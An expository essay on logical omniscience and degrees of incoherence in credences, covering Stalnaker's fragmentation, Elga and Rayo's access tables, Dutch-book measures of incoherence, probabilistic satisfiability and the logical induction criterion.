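Stalnaker had a philosophical reason for avoiding impossible worlds. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, explain that he understood a belief as a state that, in good conditions, a person is in only if the world is a certain way. Every consequence of X is true in any world where X is true, so a person who believes X also believes its consequences. On this view, a belief only divides the possible worlds into those that fit it and those that don't, so there is just one necessary truth, which is true in every world and which everybody believes.

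Stalnaker proposed that when people seem to doubt a theorem, their doubt is about words. On his account, the mathematician in 1980 who gave Fermat's theorem a credence of 0.9 doubted whether the sentence "no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for higher powers" expresses the necessary truth, but did not doubt that truth itself. Whether the sentence expresses it depends on ordinary facts about language, and in some possible worlds it does not.

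Such doubts sound strange, but they do exist. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". He can feel that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

Stalnaker saw that this was not enough. Someone who has studied a system of logic knows that its axioms express truths and that its rules lead from truths to truths. These are also facts about words, and together they entail that every theorem expresses a truth. So if beliefs about words are closed under logic, the student already knows of each theorem that it expresses a truth. Lawrence Powers, Hartry Field and, in conversation, Kripke had raised versions of this objection.

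### Dividing the mind

Stalnaker's second device was to divide the mind into fragments. A fragment is an internally coherent part of an agent's belief state that guides the agent only in some circumstances. David Lewis gave an example from Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so in a Kripke model he would have believed everything, which he did not. If no fragment contained all three beliefs, each fragment could be consistent, and he could find his way by using one at a time.

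Beliefs held in separate fragments also need not be closed under logical consequence. A person can believe in one fragment that it is raining and in another that rain will stop the match, yet not realize that the match is off until they put the two together.

Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of decision. They begin with a case in which Moriarty has given Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It would obviously be rational for him to look at it. But the answer is a logical truth, so the standard theory treats Watson as already certain of it. The theory therefore implies that looking would be irrational, since it would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

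Elga and Rayo point out that if Watson had incoherent credences, as models with impossible worlds allow, the same act could have different expected values under different descriptions. For example, we can describe pressing a piano key with the left ring finger as using that hand's second finger from the left or its fourth from the right. A theory of decision would then have to explain which description's expected value counts. Elga and Rayo avoid the problem by giving each agent more than one set of credences, each coherent over ordinary possible worlds.

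Their example is a crossword clue whose answer has the form "_ _ _ _ M T". Someone may know perfectly well how to spell "dreamt", and would say so if asked, but still be unable to fill in the blanks. An access table represents this person:

| Condition in which the person chooses | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled that way |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | High |
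| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Each row gives a coherent set of credences for one condition, and in that condition the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value according to those credences. Standard theory describes an agent whose table has only one row.

Elga and Rayo hold that what people believe depends on how they would act across the whole table, so the low number in the second row does not mean that the puzzler believes "dreamt" is not a word. Stalnaker holds instead that a person believes whatever at least one fragment contains. On his definition, the puzzler would believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it is not if the table listed a high credence for the first claim in one row and for the second claim in another.

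### Watson's bet

Logical competence also belongs to the table as a whole. Elga and Rayo call a sentence salient if the agent is attending to it, and they require each row to treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly for the sentences that are salient in that condition. If A and B are salient, the credences in that row must satisfy three conditions:

- The credence in not-A is 1 minus the credence in A.
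- The credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B".
- The credence in "A and B" is no higher than the credence in either.

This is a form of local coherence. For sentences that are not salient, the row may give weight to possible worlds where people use words such as "and" differently. This applies Stalnaker's idea about words again, so Watson can have non-zero credence that a contradictory sentence is true even though the model includes no impossible worlds.

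Moriarty later offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, because its first half is true exactly when it is sunny and its second half exactly when it is windy and not sunny. Watson can't see this at a glance. In a simple version of the model, the truth of each sentence is like an independent coin toss until the agent learns otherwise. If only three sentences are salient, his credence in the whole sentence is then at least 1/8. At 1/8 the bet looks worth £12.50, so he would gladly pay £5 for it.

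But Watson can also stop and think. The theory models his thinking as follows:

1. He attends to "S" and "not W". All the rows of his table then take in the fact that "S and not W" is true exactly when both are.
2. He attends to "S and not W" together with "S". The rows take in the fact that the first half of Moriarty's sentence is true exactly when "S" is.
3. He goes through the remaining parts in the same way. After each step he conditionalizes on the new information, so that each row discards the worlds where the words work differently.
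4. No world where Moriarty's sentence is true survives all the steps. His credence in it falls to 0, and he declines the bet.

Thinking is one of the options that Watson should compare by expected value. If his credence is 1/8 and he expects reflection to settle the question, there is a 7/8 chance that it will save him £5, so it is worth up to about £4.38. At each step he can also choose whether to think about a part of the sentence he has not looked at, a part he has already analysed, or a sweet childhood memory. The first has the highest expected value if he cares about the money and expects to learn something from it. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that deciding whether to think also takes thought, which leads to the regress that troubled Savage. They treat the expected-value rule as a test of Watson's choices, not as a procedure for him to follow.

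The theory seems to explain the case of Gottlob Frege well. Frege understood the logical system he invented but did not know that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Each obvious inference was available to Frege in some condition, but there was no single condition in which all the ones he needed were available. Russell's letter presented him with the crucial case.

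Elga and Rayo's version of local coherence can still demand too much. In an example they credit to Dogramaci, a poker player considers whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player has a credence of 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart, and 1/52 in the ace of hearts. Local coherence then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but we would not usually call a player irrational for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limit of their simple model and expect that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be messy.

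### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang grant Stalnaker both of his devices but argue, by considering a single fragment, that they still fail. Suppose a student knows in one fragment that "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" express truths. In the same fragment she knows the rule that for any sentences "A" and "B", if "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B".

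1. All of this is true in every world that the fragment leaves open.
2. Possible worlds are consistent and complete, so in each of them "the match is off" also expresses a truth. The student therefore knows this in the same fragment.
3. Her new knowledge can serve as a premise for another use of the rule, and so on to the end of any proof.

So in that fragment she knows every conclusion she could reach from those premises with that rule, however many steps it takes. A few premises and the ordinary rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complicated theorems.

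One reply is that the student never has the premises and the rule in the same fragment. But if minds are divided that finely, someone who knows "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" might not conclude that there are many fountains in Rome. The reply therefore makes people seem less competent than they are.

Another reply is that the student may know the general rule but not recognize a particular case of it. This happens with long formulas, usually because people don't see their structure. But this student understands each premise when she reaches it, so Bjerring and Tang see no reason why she should fail to recognize the case.

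Bjerring and Tang raise the same objection to Elga and Rayo. In the simple model, Watson's rows contain only the cases of a rule that involve salient sentences, so the chain stops when it reaches a sentence he is not attending to. Bjerring and Tang answer that first-year logic students do learn general rules, and a theory should be able to describe such students. They also doubt that salience can stop the chain. If A, B and "A and B" are all salient to someone, it is unclear why "B, and A and B" would not be.

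The objection seems decisive against putting a general rule into a fragment as one more piece of information. Elga and Rayo may be able to avoid it, because they do not identify beliefs with the contents of single rows. They could say that a student knows the rule if she would accept each case of it when it comes to her attention. In response to a similar suggestion from a referee, Bjerring and Tang say that students might also know the rule as a piece of information. If Elga and Rayo have to deny this, limits on attention explain most of the student's ignorance, and the theory needs a much fuller account of attention than it has.

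### Schwarz's chess player

Field objected that Stalnaker's devices could not explain some differences in behaviour. One person may believe that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with a ruler and compass, and another that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief could be true, so no possible world fits either. Yet the first person gets out a compass and the second gets out coloured pencils, and it is hard to see how their attitudes to sentences could explain the difference.

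In his 2026 post, Schwarz makes a related point with a chess game. A poor player makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two moves. Somebody could explain the mistake by saying that the opponent can move the bishop to a certain square, leaving the player only two replies, each of which allows checkmate. The player knew that the bishop could move there, and each later step is equally familiar. No unfamiliar word caused the mistake, so we can't treat it as ignorance about language. Schwarz says the player had all the necessary information but had not put it into a form useful for choosing a move.

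He found the same thing when he explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, which is 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. She could not have said at any step that she hadn't known it. The explanation only made explicit what she already knew.

Schwarz thinks impossible worlds describe such failures badly. The player would have to give some credence to an impossible situation where the move was safe. Perhaps the bishop could not move in that situation, or its move was not a threat, but neither description is plausible. Halpern and Pucella could reply that an impossible world need not settle these details, just as Alice's worlds leave multiplication unspecified. Then the situation needs no further description, but positing a world that contains only "this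 move is safe" just restates that the player thought the move was safe. It does not explain why someone who knew better thought so.

Fragments come closer, because they separate having information from being able to use it, but Schwarz still finds them too crude. People can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and he knows of no model of fragments that accounts for this. Bjerring and Tang's argument also applies to the chess case. A player choosing a move has the board and the rules in mind, and if a single fragment contains both, it also contains the checkmate that follows from them. Elga and Rayo's account of thinking doesn't help here, since they assume for simplicity that agents have perfect memories. Each logical fact that Watson works out stays available in every row and combines with the others automatically, whereas the chess player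 struggles to keep all the facts in mind at once.

Skipper and Bjerring's limit on steps distinguishes combining three facts from combining eight, but the number of steps is not the only source of difficulty. The person who can't fill in "_ _ _ _ M T" needs to recall just one word, and can immediately say how "dreamt" ends if asked. Schwarz compares this to a poorly indexed database, where the same entry may be easy to find by one route and almost impossible to find by another.

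## The view that coherence comes in degrees

An agent with a credence of 0.51 in X and 0.5 in not-X breaks the probability axioms, and so does an agent with a credence of 0.9 in each. Both are simply incoherent by de Finetti's definition, though the second is plainly further from coherence. The difference matters if nobody can be fully coherent, because we may still be able to rank people by how far they fall short. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have therefore looked for ways to measure incoherence.

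### Sure loss per unit staked

The size of the sure loss does not measure incoherence on its own, because it also depends on how much the other party bets. The agent with credences of 0.7 in X and 0.6 in not-X loses 0.30 on one pair of tickets and 300 on a thousand pairs. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, instead divide the loss by the amount staked.

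The stake on a ticket is the prize it can pay, so the two tickets have a total stake of 2, and the agent loses 0.30/2 = 0.15 per unit staked. No other mixture of tickets guarantees the bookmaker a higher rate. For example, if the bookmaker sold two tickets on X for each one on not-X, the agent would pay 2.00 and get all of it back if X were true.

The figure of 0.15 is also the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, where the distance between two sets of credences is the largest gap between them on any one claim. The coherent credences closest to 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.55 and 0.45, and both gaps are 0.15. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that the largest sure loss per unit staked always equals this distance. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof that can be pictured as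 a game. The bookmaker divides a stake of 1 among tickets, buying or selling each at the agent's price. An opponent spreads a weight of 1 over the possible worlds, which amounts to choosing coherent credences. The score is the bookmaker's average profit under those weights. Each ticket contributes its stake times the gap between the agent's credence and the opponent's, counted as negative if the bookmaker bought when the agent's credence was higher or sold when it was lower.

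1. Suppose the opponent moves first. The bookmaker then puts the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap, so the opponent's best choice is the coherent credences whose largest gap is smallest. The score is the distance to the nearest coherent credences.
2. Suppose the bookmaker moves first. The opponent then puts all the weight on the world where the bets pay the bookmaker least, so the bookmaker's best choice is the bets with the best worst case. The score is the largest sure loss.
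3. In games of this kind, the order of the moves makes no difference to the score (this is a minimax theorem). The distance and the sure loss are therefore equal.

### How to count the stakes

Prizes are only one way to measure the size of a bet. Schervish and colleagues also consider the most that the agent could lose on it and the most that the other party could lose. With several bets, they divide the sure loss either by the total of these amounts or by the largest of them. For credences of 0.7 and 0.6, this gives six answers:

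| Size of each bet | Loss divided by the total | Loss divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | 0.30/2 = 0.15 | 0.30/1 = 0.30 |
| The most the agent could lose | 0.30/1.30 ≈ 0.23 | 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 |
| The most the bookmaker could lose | 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a similar limit for a bettor who exploits the difference between a procedure's present forecast and the one it expects to make after learning more. If the two forecasts are a distance *D* apart, the bettor can take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the procedure's initial wealth. With *D* = 0.3, the limit is again 0.23.

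These choices can change which of two agents counts as more incoherent, not just the scale. Suppose Ann has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails for one coin, and 0.5 in each for another. Ben has credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails for both coins. Per unit of total stake, Ann can lose 0.15 and Ben only 0.10, so Ann counts as more incoherent. But if the bookmaker may stake up to 1 on each claim, Ben can lose 0.40 (0.20 on each coin) and Ann only 0.30.

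De Bona and Finger show that the second measure is also a distance, the sum of the gaps between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones. They adapted this measure from the philosopher Julia Staffel, who objected that the measures of Schervish and colleagues give unreasonable results in some cases. Ben's case seems to be one, because his second incoherent pair adds nothing to his rate of 0.10. Staffel's version allowed only whole tickets, but De Bona and Finger found that some incoherent agents then escape every Dutch book, so they also allow fractions of a ticket. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses a weighted average of the gaps. With equal weights, this average still ranks Ben as less coherent than Ann, but it does not grow merely because an agent answers more questions.

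Measuring bets by what the agent could lose works poorly for doubts about logic. The mathematician who gave Fermat's theorem a credence of 0.9 was certain to lose 0.10 by selling a ticket on it. That is also the most the mathematician could lose, so the rate is 1, the highest possible. A credence of 0.999 would get the same rate. Measuring bets by their prizes is much more sensible, because the rates are then 0.10 and 0.001.

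Even so, these measures give odd results if we count only the worlds that mathematics allows. Credences of 0.5 in "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and 0.5 in "it is even" are then 0.5 away from the only coherent pair. They count as more than three times as incoherent as 0.7 and 0.6 about the coin, though almost anyone would judge the credences about pi more reasonable. If we count every world the agent has not ruled out, as Hacking and Pettigrew propose, the credences about pi have a degree of incoherence of 0. So measuring incoherence by degrees does not settle which worlds to count.

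Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, respond to Savage's problem by suggesting rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. One difficulty is that an agent may not be able to work out its own rate. An agent with credence 0.9 that the digit is odd and 0.1 that it is even has a rate of 0.1 if the digit is odd and 0.9 if it is even, and the agent can't tell which without computing the digit.

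### Why get closer to coherence?

Staffel argues in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, and in joint work with Glauber De Bona, that the benefits of coherence come gradually, so people who can't be fully coherent still have reason to get closer. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Staffel first identifies what is good about full coherence, such as protection from sure loss and from accuracy dominance. She then shows that there is a way to approach coherence that brings more of these goods at every step.

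That way is the straight line to the nearest coherent credences. Halfway along it, the agent with 0.7 and 0.6 has credences of 0.625 and 0.525. The sure loss per unit staked has halved to 0.075. The squared error has fallen from 0.45 to about 0.416 if X is true, and from 0.65 to about 0.616 if X is false. In both cases, the reduction in squared error is three quarters of what the agent would get by going all the way to 0.55 and 0.45.

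Moving to coherent credences does not always help. With 0.1 in X and 0.9 in not-X, the agent would be fully coherent and safe from Dutch books, but its squared error would be 1.62 if X were true. The choice of coherent credences must also suit the measure of error. If distance is the sum of the gaps between credences, then 0.7 and 0.3 are as close to the original credences as 0.55 and 0.45, but their squared error is 0.98 if X is false. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) also notes that the best repair for incoherent credences depends on how we measure distance. With squared distance there is exactly one nearest coherent set, and *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which this also holds for other measures.

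Konek objects that an agent may know something that makes it a mistake to move to the nearest coherent credences. In one example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in each, which are more accurate than his whichever way the coin lands. But he should move to 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, because the known chance gives those credences an expected squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.5 for credences of 0.5 in each.

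Moving his credences towards 0.5 and 0.5 could also lead Joshua to make worse decisions. Suppose he uses his credence in heads to choose between two options. One pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the other costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At a credence of 0.2 he takes the second, which is worth 4.6 on average, compared with 3.8 for the first. Once his credence in heads rises above 1/3, he switches to the worse option, even though he has become harder to exploit. Konek concludes that safety from Dutch books, which a perfectly coherent conspiracy theorist also has, is a poor measure of how well credences guide action.

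This is a problem for treating the nearest coherent credences as advice, though Staffel does not claim to offer such advice in general. Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces sure loss with a measure of how good the agent's decisions are likely to be. If that measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is certain to improve the agent's standing on both measures.

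Learning raises another difficulty. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that an incoherent agent who updates in the standard way may become more or less coherent depending on what it happens to observe. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to some evidence E and 0.5 to not-E, and has these credences in the combinations:

| | E | not-E |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| not-X | 0.4 | 0.2 |

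Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in (X and E), 0.4 in (not-X and E), 0.3 in (X and not-E), and 0.2 in (not-X and not-E). Its credences in E and not-E are both 0.5, but its credences in X and not-X are both 0.6, which add up to 1.2. If it learns E, it divides its credences in (X and E) and (not-X and E) by 0.5 and gets 0.6 for X and 0.8 for not-X, which add up to 1.4. If it learns not-E, the same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. Two agents who start with the same credences and update in the same way can end up with different degrees of incoherence through luck alone, so it would be strange to call one more rational than the other on that basis.

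### Small checks and joint coherence

The conflict between 0.7 and 0.6 is easy to catch because it involves only two credences. Other conflicts appear only when we consider many credences together. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.5 to each of A, B and C, and 0 to each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C".

Anyone who checks only two of the claims and their conjunction will find no incoherence. For A and B, one can put a weight of 0.5 on worlds where only A is true and 0.5 on worlds where only B is true. But no distribution fits all six credences. By the inclusion-exclusion bound, the probability that at least one of the three claims is true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus the sum of the probabilities of the three conjunctions. Here the bound is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, and no probability can exceed 1.

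A bettor can exploit this by selling the agent a ticket on each of A, B and C for 0.50, and taking from it a ticket on each conjunction for nothing. The bettor collects 1.50 at the start, and then:

| Number of true claims | Bettor pays on A, B and C | Bettor collects on the conjunctions | Bettor's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |

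The bettor gains at least 0.50 in every case. With six tickets, that is 0.50/6, or about 0.083 per unit staked. The nearest coherent credences, 5/12 in each claim and 1/12 in each conjunction, are the same distance away.

Any five of the six credences are coherent, so checking larger groups reveals the incoherence only when the group includes all six. If we leave out the credence in "A and B", the rest fit a weight of 0.5 on a world where A and B are true and C is false, and 0.5 on a world where only C is true. If we leave out the credence in C, the rest fit worlds where C is false and exactly one of A and B is true. The other cases are similar.

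Repairing small conflicts one at a time may also leave a larger conflict behind. De Bona and Finger use an example of this kind. Suppose an agent has credence 0.55 in "A and B", 0.5 in "A and not B" and 0.8 in A. The first two conflict because they add up to 1.05, but every other pair is coherent. Lowering 0.55 to 0.5 removes that conflict, but coherence then requires a credence of 1 in A, and the agent has only 0.8.

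### Probabilistic satisfiability

Probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT, is the general problem of deciding whether some probability distribution fits a list of credences. George Boole proposed a version of it in the nineteenth century, and De Bona and Finger note that others have rediscovered it several times. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that a set of betting prices is coherent exactly when the matching PSAT problem has a solution.

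The direct way to solve the problem is to treat the weight of each possible world as an unknown number. The three-claim example has eight worlds, one for each way A, B and C can be true or false. The four worlds where at least two claims are true must have weight 0, because each makes some conjunction true. All of A's credence must then come from the world where only A is true, so that world must have weight 0.5. The same is true for B and C. These three weights add up to 1.5, but the total must be 1, so there is no solution.

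With 100 basic claims there are more than 10³⁰ worlds, so nobody could write out all the unknowns. PSAT is NP-complete, which means first that a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. If any distribution fits *m* credences, then one exists that gives weight to at most *m* + 1 worlds, and anyone given those worlds and weights can check the credences by adding. It also means that a method that solved every case of PSAT quickly would do the same for every other problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check. The reason is that PSAT includes the case of an agent whose only credence is 1 in a long sentence. That credence is coherent exactly when some combination of true and false for the basic claims makes the sentence true, and deciding whether such a combination exists is the best-known NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists doubt that any method could solve all such cases quickly.

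A "no" answer is harder to prove. A Dutch book would show that the credences are incoherent, but to confirm that a set of bets is a Dutch book, one has to know that it makes a profit in every world. Four rows are enough in the table above because only the number of true claims matters, but there may be no such shortcut for other sets of bets.

Some large cases are still manageable. According to De Bona and Finger, programs that add worlds only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities.

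### Bettors with limited reach

If a full check is too hard, an agent can check small groups. Dragonevskiy describes such checks in terms of bettors who may combine only a limited number of claims in one set of bets. Let *k* be that limit. The result has three parts:

- The most that these bettors can gain for certain, per unit staked, equals the largest distance from coherence in any group of credences they can bet on.
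- Raising *k* never lowers this gain, and when *k* reaches the number of claims, it equals the agent's full degree of incoherence.
- For any fixed *k*, the time needed to check all the groups grows only as a power of the number of claims, while the full check is NP-complete.

Dragonevskiy presents the mathematics as standard and claims only that the link between limited bettors and limited checks is new. This link is useful because it gives partial coherence a definite meaning. For example, the agent with the three claims is safe from every bettor who combines at most five of its credences, but loses to one who can combine all six.

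Even a fixed limit can require a lot of checking. Among 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but over a billion groups of six. A single claim can also cause difficulty. Watson's credence of 1/8 in Moriarty's contradictory sentence about the weather is incoherent by itself, and a longer sentence of that kind could be beyond anyone's ability to check. The result therefore applies only where the logical connections within each small group are already known or easy to work out.

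### When a full check is not feasible

Suppose an agent has done every check its resources allow, and its credences are still jointly incoherent. Other credences would be more accurate in every logically possible case, so Smithies could say that the agent falls short of an ideal without being to blame. On Hacking's view, the agent need not have violated any requirement, since it may not have ruled out the cases that would make its credences coherent. On either view, this agent can be excused, but an agent that could easily have found the incoherence cannot.

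An agent's excuse has to rest on the difficulty of its particular case. The general hardness of PSAT does not excuse the agent with the three claims, who only has to notice that its zeros rule out any two of them being true together, and that three claims that exclude each other can't each have a probability of 0.5. Likewise, a high degree of incoherence does not make an agent more blameworthy. Measured against the mathematically possible worlds, the doubt about pi has a degree of 0.5 and takes an enormous computation to correct, while the credences about the coin have a degree of 0.15 and take one addition.

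One might still ask agents to be as coherent as their limits allow. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that this can cost them accuracy. Its example is a person who judges which of two cities is larger from clues such as whether a city has an airport. A simple method is to go through the clues, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first one on which the cities differ. Its verdicts never go round in a circle, but a single clue can outweigh all the others. A more careful method continues until one city is two clues ahead. Suppose three cities have these scores:

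| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The careful method ranks A above B and B above C, but also C above A. The simple method avoids this cycle, but it would probably make more mistakes over many pairs of cities. This is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's result. Some coherent set of credences may well be better than the careful judge's, but switching to the simpler method is not a good way to find it.

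An agent that can't remove its incoherence can still avoid sure loss by buying below its credences and selling above them by a wide enough margin. With a margin of 0.15, the agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 pays 0.55 and 0.45 for its tickets, a total of 1. A margin on each side equal to the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones is always enough, because coherent prices then lie between the buying and selling prices. For the three claims, this margin is 1/12. The agent gives up some bets that it considers good, and it has to guess how wide a margin it needs, since finding the exact distance would also tell it whether its credences are coherent.

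## The view that coherence is owed only in the long run

An agent that can't remove all its incoherence today may remove more of it tomorrow, as it finds more proofs. Perhaps we should judge how its credences develop over time instead of how they fit together on a given day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this standard precise. An agent fails it only if someone with limited time to think could win an unlimited amount by betting against its credences over an endless series of days. An agent that meets the standard is called a logical inductor.

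The proposal resembles Hacking's, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that his approach leaves open what credences an agent should have before it finds a proof. On Hacking's view, someone who has not computed the googolth digit of pi may have a credence of 0.99 that it is 7, and likewise for every other digit they have not computed, provided that their credences in the ten possible values of each digit add up to 1. This person would be wrong about nine times out of ten, and a good theory should give grounds for criticizing their credences.

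### A market in sentences

The standard treats credences as prices in a market:

- The market gives every sentence of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, a price from 0 to 1 each day. The price of φ on day *n*, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's credence in φ on that day.
- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list for day *n* might contain everything that Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) can prove in at most *n* characters.
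- A trader is a program that issues orders each day to buy and sell tickets at that day's prices. It is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The theory uses plausible worlds to value tickets on unsettled sentences. A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Each new theorem can rule out some of these worlds, much as reasoning rules out Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash balance, which may be negative, plus 1 for each ticket it has bought on a sentence true in that world and minus 1 for each such ticket it has sold.

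Let Tᵢ be the trader's orders on day *i*, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be its net worth in world W after day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : *n* is any day, and W is plausible on day *n* }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one ticket every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's net worth is lowest after day 9, at −4.50 in worlds where the sentence is false. From day 10 onwards, its net worth after day *n* is 0.50 × *n* in every plausible world. This grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the market had corrected the price to 1 on day 20, the trader's gain would have stopped at 9.50, which the criterion allows.

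A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. Ten tickets on A at 0.20 and ten on B at 0.30 cost 5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

Under the new criterion, unlike de Finetti's definition, an agent is at fault only if an efficient program could find the winning bets and keep winning without limit while risking only a limited amount. A mathematician who doubts an unproved theorem is therefore not at fault merely because a bookmaker who happens to know that it is true could win a bet against her.

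Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, some sentences would have no stable price. One example is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 0.50." If its price is below 0.50, it is true and worth buying; otherwise, it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would trade at every price, but a trader whose orders change continuously must pass through a price at which it does neither. Over time, a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 0.50.

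### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce prices that meet the criterion. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The program lists all the efficient traders, and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It makes several versions of each trader with different budgets. A version with a budget of *b* can never lose more than *b* in any plausible world.
3. It combines all the versions into one large trader, the firm, and gives each version a small share of the firm's business. For example, the version of trader *k* with budget *b* might have its orders scaled down by a factor of 2^(*k* + *b*). The possible losses then add up to at most 2.
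4. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The last step is easiest to see with a single sentence. If the firm would buy tickets at every price, the program sets the price at 1, where a buyer cannot gain. If the firm would sell at every price, the program sets the price at 0, where a seller cannot gain. Otherwise the firm buys at some prices and sells at others, so by continuity there is a price at which it does neither.

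When there are many sentences to price at once, a rule can raise the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lower the price of whatever it wants to sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm gains nothing in any world. A program may only be able to approximate them, but if it limits the firm's gain to 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second and so on, the total never exceeds 1.

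So the firm can't exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader can either. If one could, its losses would have some limit, and the version of it with a large enough budget would trade exactly as it does. That version's gains would be unlimited even after scaling, and the other versions could lose no more than 2, so the firm would exploit the market too.

The method works only because the market has more time to compute than any trader it faces. A trader with unlimited time could work out each digit of pi in advance and buy the winning ticket at 0.10. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes a similar situation for ordinary asset prices. Given the code of any trading program, one can compute a series of prices on which the program never profits. But given the code for a series of prices that moves every day, one can write a trading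 program that profits every day.

### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the guarantees are proved by showing that if one failed, some efficient trader could make unlimited money from the failure.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy one ticket at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 0.20 each time and never risking more than 0.40.

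The prices the market settles on are coherent. If X settled at 0.7 and not-X at 0.6, a trader could sell one ticket on each every day and gain about 0.30 a day without risk. Similar traders could profit if a theorem settled below 1, or if the axioms ruled out A and B both being true but the price of "A or B" did not settle at the sum of their prices.

It is easy to become certain of every theorem eventually. A program could assign every sentence probability 0 until its proof appeared and 1 afterwards, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to know what to think of a conjecture. A logical inductor is also guaranteed to learn patterns before it has the proofs. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, however hard they are to prove, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor assigns to the *n*th theorem on day *n*, approaches 1 as *n* grows.

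For example, suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. One can prove it for a given input only by running the program, which takes longer and longer as the inputs grow. A trader could buy a ticket on "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" whenever the price on day *n* was below 0.90, wait for the run to finish, and collect 1 before buying another. It would gain at least 0.10 each time and never risk more than one ticket at a time. So the price on day *n* must eventually stay above 0.90, and the same argument works for any other figure below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

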